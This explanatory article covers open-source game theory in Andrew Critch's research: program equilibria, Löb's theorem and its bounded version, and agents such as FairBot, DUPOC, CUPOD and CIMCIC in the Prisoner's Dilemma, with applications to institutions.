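# Open-source game theory in Andrew Critch's research agenda

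## What is open-source game theory, and how did Critch come to it?

Open-source game theory is the study of agents that can read each other's decision procedures before they act. In the simplest case, the agents are computer programs, and each receives the other's source code as input. They can also be institutions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the example of one company reading another's bylaws. "Open-source" here means only that the other player can read the code, whatever its software licence.

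Open-source game theory studies games in which players can inspect the mechanism that will produce each other's moves. In standard game theory, players usually know the rules, the payoffs and often that the other side is rational, but they cannot inspect this mechanism. When they can, some textbook results no longer hold, most famously one about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proved in 2016 that this change does not depend on unlimited computing power. He later applied the idea to institutions.

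### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
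| **Defect** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the other player defects, a player gets 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting therefore earns either player one more point, whatever the other does.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. No pair in which a player cooperates, even with some probability, is an equilibrium, because that player would gain by always defecting. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 2. Coordinating through a shared random signal (a "correlated equilibrium") does not help, because a player whose signal is "cooperate" still gains a point by defecting.

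Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that rational players should cooperate anyway, and Douglas Hofstadter later called the reasoning "superrationality". The other player is as rational as I am and faces the same problem, so they will decide whatever I decide, and the real choice is between 2 each and 1 each. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that decision theorists dispute whether similarity of mind is enough to support this argument. Nothing in the rules of the game links one player's choice to the other's, but access to source code provides a link that a player can check.

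### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, moved the game up a level. Two programmers each submit a program in an agreed language, and a computer runs both. Each program can treat the other as a file and read it before choosing a move. The programmers are therefore playing a larger game, in which the strategies are programs, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that larger game. In symbols, programs (p₁, …, pₙ) for n players form a program equilibrium if no player i has an alternative program p′ᵢ with

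Uᵢ(p₁, …, p′ᵢ, …, pₙ) > Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ),

where Uᵢ is player i's expected payoff.

Tennenholtz's one-line program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own, and otherwise defects. When both programmers submit it, the programs cooperate and each programmer gets 2. A programmer who submits anything else faces an opponent that defects, and can get at most 1. So neither gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once. Others had described programs with this behaviour before, and Barasz and colleagues credit J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee with the same device.

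Tennenholtz's second theorem is much more general. Each player in a game has a "threat point", the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 1, since the opponent can always defect. The theorem shows that some program equilibrium produces any given combination of strategies, including randomised ones, that gives every player at least their threat point. The programs play their assigned strategies as long as all their texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player.

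This result is powerful, but it makes behaviour hard to predict because very different outcomes can be equilibria. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other cooperates half the time. The first averages 1 and the second 2.5. This unequal outcome passes the test and is also a program equilibrium. So is mutual defection, when both programmers submit programs that always defect. Tennenholtz proved that readable code makes cooperation possible between self-interested programmers, but left open which of the many equilibria they would reach.

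The cooperative equilibrium is also fragile. Suppose a programmer adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, to one of two identical copies of Tennenholtz's program. The copies still follow the same instructions, but their texts no longer match, so both defect and each programmer's payoff drops from 2 to 1. Critch, who calls this kind of program IsMeBot, uses this example to show how easily cooperation breaks down. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise describe Tennenholtz's equilibria as "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

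Barasz and colleagues consider two obvious repairs. A programmer could attach a list of acceptable partners. This lets the program cooperate with a few more opponents, but a person, rather than the program, has to work out in advance who belongs on the list. Or the program could simulate its opponent to see what the opponent does. If the opponent does the same, the simulations nest forever and neither program reaches a decision.

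### Löb's theorem

The 2014 authors took another route, through a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Fix a formal proof system that is strong enough for arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By coding proofs as numbers, one can write sentences in such a system that are about the system's own proofs. Let ⊢ p mean that the system proves p, and let □p be the sentence, inside the system, that a proof of p exists. Löb's theorem is:

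If ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p.

In words, if a proof system proves "if p is provable, then p", it proves p.

*The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2*, a blog post Critch wrote for a general audience, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote. The sentence "If I can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then it is true" seems reasonable, but by Löb's theorem, a system that could prove that sentence could also prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove this only of statements that it can already prove.

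This is mostly a limitation for mathematicians, but programmers can use it as a tool, because they can make "if p is provable, then p" true by writing it into the code.

### Cooperation without copies

Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky did this. Their paper came out of a workshop held in April 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the theory of advanced AI. Their basic agent, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise.

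Suppose two strangers separately write FairBots, and the two programs meet. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". A four-step argument shows what happens.

1. By the first program's definition, □B → A: if there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first cooperates.
2. By the second program's definition, □A → B.
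3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the original result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof and otherwise defects, so its code supplies the premise of Löb's theorem for cooperation but not for defection. Mutual defection is therefore not as stable as mutual cooperation, even though two programs that find no proof will both defect.

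Two FairBots still cooperate if one has an added comment, because the comment changes the program's text but not what one can prove about its behaviour. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different proof systems, provided the systems have enough in common for the argument above to work. As long as arithmetic proves no falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it never ends up with 0 in the payoffs above. Barasz and colleagues call such an agent "unexploitable".

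FairBot has a weakness by the standard of self-interest. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. A second agent, PrudentBot, was built to fix this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, as does another PrudentBot, so both sides cooperate in those pairings.

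The second test needs a slightly stronger proof system than the first. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that Peano arithmetic contains no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. This requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an extra axiom in its second search.

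All of this assumes agents that nobody could build. FairBot defects when no proof of any length exists, and no computer program can decide this for arbitrary statements. Barasz and colleagues knew this but did not think it mattered much. They wrote that logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that their own results would carry over with suitable parameters.

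### Critch's route to the problem

Critch was not convinced. He knew the work early, as the 2014 paper's acknowledgments show, and came to it from mathematics and finance. In 2013 he finished a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, on algebraic geometry applied to statistics and machine learning. By then he had cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on decision-making. In 2014 and 2015 he traded stocks by algorithm, at Jane Street according to MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015). He joined MIRI's research team on 1 September 2015, as MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) announced, and stayed until 2017. He then worked full-time at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) until 2021, when he cofounded the company Encultured AI. As of August 2026, his website lists his main job as full-time chief executive of that company, which now does business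 as HealthcareAgents; the same entry includes theMultiplicity.ai. He still lists about one day a week as a research scientist at CHAI. His smaller roles include advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes philanthropic money, and serving as president of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit he founded to support research groups.

In his first autumn at MIRI, Critch helped run a Berkeley seminar on provability, decision theory and AI. His blog posts on the subject centre on IndignationBot, a program whose behaviour is stranger than FairBot's. IndignationBot defects exactly when it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. It defects even against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. To see why, let p be "IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot", and suppose p has a proof. Then the system can also prove "if IndignationBot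 cooperates, CooperateBot defects", because in logic an if-then statement with a false first half counts as true. That proof makes IndignationBot defect, so p holds. Hence □p → p, and p follows by Löb's theorem. The argument uses no fact about CooperateBot, so a program that may have been meant as a cautious cooperator defects against every opponent, as DefectBot does.

Critch thought that an AI system able to reason about its own source code might well show such surprises, and he wanted to know whether they were real or a product of the infinite search. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, he writes that his "biggest complaint" about the 2014 paper was that its agents are not algorithms at all. Other readers had the same worry, according to MIRI's announcement of his 2016 paper. Several people assured Critch that the bounded versions would work, but in *The Problem of IndignationBot,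 Part 4*, he recalls that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and suspected that people sometimes leave something unwritten because it is false.

In this case it was true. In February 2016 he released a proof of a bounded Löb theorem, along with the result that FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate. (He and his coauthors renamed the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", in 2022.) His caution still looks justified for the wider family of agents in the 2014 paper. Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still unclear to them whether existing results in logic were enough to give bounded versions of all those agents.

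### The name

The field had no settled name at this point. Tennenholtz wrote about program equilibrium, and Barasz and colleagues about a Prisoner's Dilemma with "source-code swap". Critch's 2016 paper has a section headed "Open-source Prisoner's Dilemma", which applies "open-source" to a single game. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the work online in April 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Its full title ends with "open-source game theory", which applies the term to a whole subject.

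The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, soon adopted the term. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), cites Critch's 2019 paper for the term and applies it to all models of agents that are transparent to one another. The sentence citing Critch was already in the version of the agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2019. More recently, Todorov, t Napel and Müller open the abstract of *Parametric Open Source Games*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, with the term. They extend the framework to players whose strategies are lists of numerical parameters, as in a neural network.

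Critch gave the term its fullest definition in 2022, with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. They start from Tennenholtz's two levels, the game between the agents and the larger game between their designers. Earlier theorists had mostly asked which choices by the designers are in equilibrium. Critch and colleagues want to study the games between open-source agents whether or not the designers are in equilibrium, and they consider this the more fundamental subject. An equilibrium between designers presupposes that each can tell what would happen if they submitted a different program. IndignationBot gives reason to doubt that assumption, since its code is only a few lines long and it does the opposite of what most people would expect from reading it. Critch and colleagues argue that if designers cannot foresee the outcome of even one game between two programs they have in front of them, it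 makes little sense to model them as being in equilibrium.

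## How can two programs that read each other's code come to cooperate?

Critch's answer starts with DUPOC, a limited version of FairBot whose search for a proof always ends. It comes with a number k, the length in characters of the longest proof it will consider. Given an opponent's source code, DUPOC(k) checks every string of up to k characters, in alphabetical order, for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC(k). If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. This search is impractically slow, and faster ones exist, but the argument below does not depend on the order in which a program tries the proofs.

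The value of k, the limit on proof length in characters, matters a great deal. CooperateBot always cooperates, yet DUPOC(10) defects against it because no proof of that fact fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, DUPOC finds a proof and cooperates. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out a proof of this kind by hand.

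Now suppose that DUPOC(k) meets an exact copy of itself, and k is enormous, say a trillion. Do the two programs cooperate?

### Why most people expect defection

Each copy of DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Since the copies are identical, each has to prove that DUPOC(k) cooperates, but DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it finds that proof.

Most people conclude that the search must fail. They reason that to prove the second copy cooperates, the first copy must prove that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates, which requires a proof that the first finds a proof about the second, and so on forever. An infinitely long proof does not fit into a trillion characters, so they expect both searches to end without a proof and both programs to defect.

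Some people reach the same answer by arguing that cooperation and defection both seem consistent: if a proof exists, both programs cooperate, and if no proof exists, both defect. They reason that if nothing in the code favours one outcome, no short proof can settle the matter, so the programs defect by default. Others try to work down to smaller limits, as one would solve a game repeated a fixed number of times by starting from the last round, but this doesn't work because DUPOC(k) searches for proofs about DUPOC(k), and the behaviour of DUPOC(k − 1) doesn't affect what it does.

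By 2016 Critch had put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. By 2022 he and his colleagues had also asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. These polls were informal.

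Critch also set out a more technical reason for doubt before he had a proof. Löb's theorem requires the premise "if p has a proof, then p", where the proof can have any length. The code of a limited program supplies only "if p has a *short* proof, then p". For one fixed limit, even one as large as 10¹⁰⁰, this weaker premise is not enough to apply the theorem. Critch thought the cooperation of the 2014 programs might be a peculiarity of infinity, like the way an infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself.

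### The bounded Löb theorem

The way out is to stop treating k as one fixed number and to prove something about all values of k at once. Write □(n, p) for the sentence "p has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that gives a length limit for each k. The bounded Löb theorem is:

Suppose a proof system can prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of length at most f(k), then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold k̂ such that the system can also prove that p(k) is true for every k > k̂.

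Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k from some value onwards, if p(k) has a proof within the limit f(k), then p(k) is true. Then the system also proves p(k) outright for every k above some threshold.

"Fast enough" depends on how long it takes to write numbers and check proofs. Writing the number k takes about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, so a trillion takes about 40. If f grew more slowly than lg k, no proof of length f(k) would be long enough to include k. The premise would then be true of any statement, because no proof of it would be short enough to count, and the theorem would "prove" falsehoods. So f(k) has to stay above a large enough multiple of lg k.

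The argument uses proofs about proofs. To check a proof of some statement, the system must be able to write out a second proof that the first is valid. Critch and colleagues assume that the second proof is at most a fixed number of times longer than the first, which they consider realistic for practical proof systems. Under this assumption, f(k) only has to outgrow lg k, as above. Critch's original theorem allows the length of the second proof to be any computable function of the length of the first, provided f grows fast enough to compensate.

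The assumption of a fixed multiple is stronger than necessary. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, assume only that checking time is polynomial in the length of the proof. This still fits within DUPOC's limit of k when k is large. For example, when k is a trillion, the cube of lg k is only about 64,000. Exponential checking time might not fit, because an exponential of lg k is a power of k and may exceed k.

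### The proof, step by step

The proof needs a second length limit, g(k), that is well above lg k but well below f(k). For DUPOC, f(k) is k, and g(k) can be the square root of k. If k is a trillion, lg k is about 40, which is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write k, while g(k) is a million characters and f(k) is a trillion.

1. **A sentence that refers to itself.** For each k, build a sentence Ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". In symbols, Ψ(k) ↔ (□(g(k), Ψ(k)) → p(k)). A standard result in logic, the fixed point theorem, guarantees that such a sentence exists. Nobody has yet shown whether it is true.

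2. **Combining proofs.** Suppose that Ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters. A few more lines turn it into a proof of what Ψ(k) is equivalent to, namely □(g(k), Ψ(k)) → p(k). The system can also check the original proof, and the written-out check is a proof of □(g(k), Ψ(k)). Those are an if-then statement and its "if" part, so together they give a proof of p(k).

3. **Adding up the lengths.** The original proof takes at most g(k) characters, the check takes at most a fixed multiple of g(k), and the extra lines take at most a multiple of lg k. For large k the total is below f(k), because g was chosen to leave room. The system can verify this arithmetic, so it proves □(g(k), Ψ(k)) → □(f(k), p(k)) for all large k.

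4. **Using the premise.** By assumption, □(f(k), p(k)) → p(k). Joining this to step 3 gives □(g(k), Ψ(k)) → p(k). But this is exactly the condition that Ψ(k) expresses, so the system has now proved Ψ(k) for all large k.

5. **Closing the loop.** Steps 1 to 4 are a single general argument, whose length is some fixed number of characters that does not depend on k. To get Ψ(k) for a particular k, one adds a few lines that substitute the number, at a cost of some multiple of lg k. Since g(k) outgrows this total, the proof of Ψ(k) fits within g(k) characters once k is large enough. So □(g(k), Ψ(k)) is true, the system can prove that it is, and by step 4 it proves p(k).

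The parameter k matters in step 5 because a general proof about all the programs DUPOC(1), DUPOC(2) and so on has a fixed length, while the programs' limits grow without bound. Once k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit.

The parameter also made existing mathematics insufficient. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied the lengths of proofs of limited consistency statements since the 1980s. According to Critch, this work did not quite apply because statements about these programs often mention the length of the proofs written about them. Without that complication, he writes, he could probably have given a fairly quick proof by citing Pudlák.

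### DUPOC against DUPOC

Let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", and let f(k) = k. DUPOC(k) is coded to cooperate if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. So □(k, p(k)) → p(k) holds for every k, and the system can prove this by following the code. This satisfies the premise of the bounded Löb theorem, so for every k above some threshold, the system proves that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. Since the system proves only true statements, both programs cooperate.

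The proof uses only the fact that each program would find a short enough proof if there were one. It never traces one program's search inside the other's, so the regress that most people expect does not occur. For this choice of p(k), Critch and colleagues paraphrase Ψ as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate."

Critch and colleagues still found the argument somewhat unsatisfying, because Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to anything the programs do. They asked whether a self-referring proof could replace the self-referring sentence. The proof would begin "This proof is a proof of C", conclude that C is provable, and derive C from the premise. In *Open technical problem*, a forum post from November 2022, Critch explains that this is attractive because people are used to documents that refer to themselves, such as a contract that mentions "this agreement", whereas isolated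 sentences that refer to themselves are rare and confusing.

James Payor found a different shortcut. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states it for a group of people, with x standing for "everyone in the group cooperates":

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Here □x again means that x has a proof of any length. The derivation does not need Ψ. If x is true, then □x → x is also true, so a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x. By the assumption, that gives x. The system has therefore proved □x → x, so □(□x → x) holds. Applying the assumption once more gives x.

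In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, posted in February 2023, Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The shorter proof uses different agents, which look for a proof that the group would cooperate if its cooperation were provable, whereas DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. The lemma makes the idea easier to grasp, but it doesn't replace the bounded theorem because it places no limit on proof length.

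### How secure is the result?

Within months of the paper's release, Patrick Stevens raised an objection in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (2016). He accepted that the theorem might be true but worried that the threshold k̂ could be larger than every ordinary whole number. The standard axioms of arithmetic describe the ordinary whole numbers, but they also fit number systems that contain extra elements larger than all of these, and a program reasoning from the axioms cannot distinguish between these systems. If k̂ were one of the extra elements, no DUPOC that anyone could run would reach it.

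The proof gives good reason to think otherwise. The threshold comes from comparing lengths. One of these is the length of a proof that one could in principle write down, so it is an ordinary finite number. The system must also be able to verify the comparisons, which is routine arithmetic for a simple limit such as f(k) = k.

Earlier papers had only listed the properties a proof system should have. Duclaux and colleagues have since chosen a specific system and used Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step, to prove that DUPOC cooperates with itself. Their theorem is about ordinary numbers and holds for every sufficiently large k. It is part of a library of about 159,000 lines, most of it written by AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models.

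How large k must be is still unknown. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists as an open problem how many characters the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion might need, given the length of a proof of its premise. Levine writes that a good upper bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget", and also suggests running small cases and recording the lowest k at which cooperation appears. The survey refers to a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument, which suggests that some step of the original needed fixing, but the Lean proof establishes that DUPOC cooperates with its copy when k is large enough.

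### From copies to strangers

Critch's second theorem covers programs written by different people, so it goes further than Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own. The theorem relies on a property he calls G-fairness, where G is a function that gives a program extra proof length when its opponent's code is long.

An agent with limit k is G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. The proof system must also be able to prove that the agent behaves this way. The theorem is that for any two G-fair agents, there is a threshold such that they cooperate whenever both their limits are above it, even if the limits differ.

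The extra length is needed because a proof about an opponent has to name that opponent. Suppose A's limit is a million characters and B's limit is a number with ten million digits. A could not write down B's limit, let alone prove anything about it. But B's code contains that number, and G extends A's search to match the length of the code.

Given this allowance, the bounded Löb theorem can be used to prove that A and B cooperate. Let p(k) be "A and B cooperate with each other for all limits m and n greater than k". Suppose p(k) has a proof of about k/2 characters. Adding a few lines that fill in particular values of m and n gives each agent a proof that the other cooperates, and the allowance ensures that this proof fits within both agents' limits. Each agent is G-fair, so each cooperates, and p(k) is true. The theorem's premise, that a short proof of p(k) would make p(k) true, therefore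 holds.

This argument doesn't require the agents to have identical source code, so they can cooperate even if they are worded differently or written in different programming languages, as long as the proofs stay short enough. Tennenholtz's program defects against DUPOC because their source code differs. DUPOC therefore finds no proof of cooperation and also defects, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

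The agents can also follow different rules. Critch and colleagues describe an agent called CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with DUPOC, and DUPOC with it. Two CIMCICs also cooperate for large k, even though each might seem to be stuck waiting for the other.

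G-fairness alone does not protect an agent, because the definition covers only what the agent does when there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CooperateBot always cooperates, so it is G-fair, but DefectBot exploits it every time. DUPOC, like FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it, whatever the value of k.

Two DUPOCs with a large enough limit are therefore in a program equilibrium. A programmer who replaces one of them faces a DUPOC that cooperates only with cooperators. The replacement gets 2 if both programs cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates but the DUPOC cannot prove that it will. It never gets the 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, so the programmer gains nothing by switching.

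The last of these cases, in which a program cooperates and still gets 0, is a drawback. DUPOC requires legible cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify within its limit, so an opponent with badly tangled code may cooperate and get nothing for it. Critch and colleagues regard this requirement as a virtue because it rewards programs for being easy to understand. DUPOC also rewards programs that reward legibility in others, as any G-fair agent does. They left open when a population containing DUPOCs would come to consist entirely of such agents.

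Duclaux and colleagues give a partial answer using simulations with eight programs, including DUPOC and DefectBot, in which higher-scoring programs become more common. Every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. Sometimes only DUPOC survived, but usually two more trusting programs survived alongside it. Some of the outcomes used in the simulations depend on an unproved assumption about proof lengths. With the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations still reached full cooperation. Eight programs is a very small number, but the result fits what we would expect from the theorem.

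### Does causal decision theory get this wrong?

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent should choose the act with the best effects, treating anything the act cannot influence as fixed. In the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, that act is defection, because one player's move doesn't influence the other's. Critch argued in 2016 that the theory is wrong about programs like DUPOC.

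Once DUPOC has found its proof, its opponent is certain to cooperate. A causal reasoner in this position would treat the opponent's move as settled and defect, for 3 points instead of 2. But a program that reasoned like this would never reach this position, because it would defect whatever it concluded about its opponent, and an opponent that reads its code could detect this. Two DUPOCs get 2 points each, while a causal reasoner facing DUPOC gets 1. The causal reasoner's mistake is to hold the opponent's cooperation fixed while varying its own move, when the opponent cooperates only because it has a proof that the other program will too.

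A defender of causal decision theory can reasonably reply that the argument is about the wrong choice. By the time DUPOC is running, its code has settled what it will do. The programmer makes the choice before the opponent reads the code, and that choice does influence the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues describe program games this way, explaining that a player who switches from DUPOC to a program that defects against DUPOC will face defection in return. Causal decision theory, which weighs only the effects of each submission, therefore also recommends that a programmer who expects to meet DUPOC submit DUPOC or a program that cooperates with it.

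The answer applies only to the extent that the opponent can detect a change of program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player could always swap in a program that makes a different move, without the opponent detecting the change, the equilibrium outcomes would be those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept all of Critch's mathematics and explain that the programs cooperate because choosing a program affects what the opponent reads.

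The remaining dispute is about an agent that keeps deliberating after others have read its code. If it is a causal reasoner then, it will defect, others will foresee this, and it will do worse than DUPOC. Under causal decision theory, it would have been rational for the agent to rewrite itself beforehand, but it is not rational to cooperate now. Critch's argument is therefore a strong reason not to build a causal reasoner whose code others will read, but a weaker reason to reject causal decision theory as an account of rational choice, since the theory can itself justify building a different kind of agent.

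### Why Critch thought it mattered for AI

In 2016 Critch presented the work as a step from idealised reasoners to real ones. The theorems of Löb and Gödel have consequences for systems that reason about themselves with unlimited resources, but real systems have limited memory and speed. The bounded theorem shows that AI systems with these limits, if they can read and write proofs about one another, could also reach outcomes that ordinary game theory rules out for a one-shot game.

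Critch's acknowledgements credit Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the 2014 paper, with having expected a result of this kind.

After working through the proof, Critch wrote that Löb's theorem no longer seemed to him a quirk of logical systems. He thought it might be a more general way in which self-referring reasoning reaches an answer, and that it could appear even in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning. He offered no proof of this and admitted that it was much harder to make precise. But he invited anyone close to building a neural network that could reason about itself to contact him so they could work out together whether it was something to worry about.

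## What does the theory say about companies and other institutions?

In their 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues model an institution as an open-source agent whose source code represents the procedures the institution will follow. Adam Kalai and three coauthors, who published a related theorem in 2010, were also thinking of commitments between human institutions, as in legal contracts and price competition. In his work on program games, Tennenholtz was mainly thinking of software that does business over the internet.

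In this model, an institution is a player. Economists and political scientists more often use the word for the rules that players act under, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses it that way too. Institutions in that sense can support cooperation by linking one game to later ones, as trade negotiations do, by changing the payoffs, or by making promises binding. The 2022 paper uses none of these mechanisms. Two institutions meet once, with fixed payoffs, and each can see how the other makes its decisions.

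All the theorems in the paper are about programs. What they imply for a company depends on how closely it resembles a program, and the paper offers suggestions and conjectures about that.

### The trusting program that ends up defecting

CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") is the mirror image of DUPOC. CUPOD(k) searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

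CUPOD never exploits its opponent. It defects only when it has a proof that the opponent will defect, and the proof system proves only true statements. Opponents can exploit CUPOD, however. With a proof limit of ten characters, for example, CUPOD can't prove even that DefectBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. DUPOC, by contrast, never cooperates with a defector, but it sometimes defects against a cooperator. Many readers therefore expected that two CUPODs would cooperate more easily than two DUPOCs.

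When k is large, two CUPODs both defect and get 1 each, while two DUPOCs both cooperate and get 2 each.

The proof is the same as the one for DUPOC, with cooperation and defection swapped. A short enough proof that both CUPODs defect would make both defect. People tend to look at what each program does by default because they expect the search to end without finding a proof. With a long enough limit, the search finds a proof, and each program does what it was written to do when it finds one.

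With a very short proof limit, the default does decide the outcome. Two copies of CUPOD(10) cooperate because no relevant proof fits into ten characters, and two copies of DUPOC(10) defect for the same reason. So as the programs get better at analysing each other, CUPODs switch from cooperating to defecting, and DUPOCs from defecting to cooperating.

### Programs that check a conditional

CIMCIC has less to prove than DUPOC, because it only needs to show that *if* it cooperates, the opponent will too. It cooperates only when it has proved this, so no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

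Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other by the following argument. If there were a short proof that they both cooperate, each program could add a few lines to turn it into a proof of its own conditional, because an if-then statement is true when its second half is true. Both would then cooperate. A short proof of mutual cooperation would therefore guarantee mutual cooperation, so the bounded Löb theorem again implies that they do cooperate. The same argument covers CIMCIC against DUPOC.

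James Payor gives a more direct argument for that last pairing in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), ignoring limits on proof length. If CIMCIC cooperates, it must have found a proof. DUPOC can check this, so it can prove that CIMCIC cooperates, and it cooperates too. This reasoning amounts to a proof that CIMCIC's cooperation implies DUPOC's, which is the proof CIMCIC searches for. Payor notes that DUPOC has to know that CIMCIC never cooperates for reasons DUPOC cannot see.

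*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) extended these results to a mixed group of programs, again without limits on proof length. DUPOC, CIMCIC, a slightly modified PrudentBot and a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the result all cooperate with one another. This is encouraging if the programs stand for institutions, since two companies will rarely have adopted the same rule.

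DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection") is IndignationBot with a limit on proof length, and it was meant to pre-empt exploitation. The 2022 paper proves that two DIMCIDs defect against each other, as do DIMCID and CUPOD. The paper's answer to an exercise marked "easy" is that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

That answer is wrong. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough. Their argument is essentially the one Critch used years earlier for IndignationBot. The mistake tends to support the paper's claim that people cannot reliably predict what even a few lines of such code will do.

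The table lists all ten pairings of the four programs, for large k.

| Pairing | Outcome | Status in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both cooperate | Theorem |
| CIMCIC and CIMCIC | Both cooperate | Theorem |
| DUPOC and CIMCIC | Both cooperate | Theorem |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both defect | Theorem |
| DIMCID and DIMCID | Both defect | Theorem |
| CUPOD and DIMCID | Both defect | Theorem |
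| DUPOC and CUPOD | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates | **Open**, with this outcome as the conjecture; Duclaux and colleagues later proved it for their proof system |
| DUPOC and DIMCID | Both defect | **Open**; Duclaux and colleagues later proved this outcome |
| CUPOD and CIMCIC | Unknown | **Open**, and still open |
| CIMCIC and DIMCID | Both defect | Not discussed; follows because DIMCID always defects and nobody can exploit CIMCIC |

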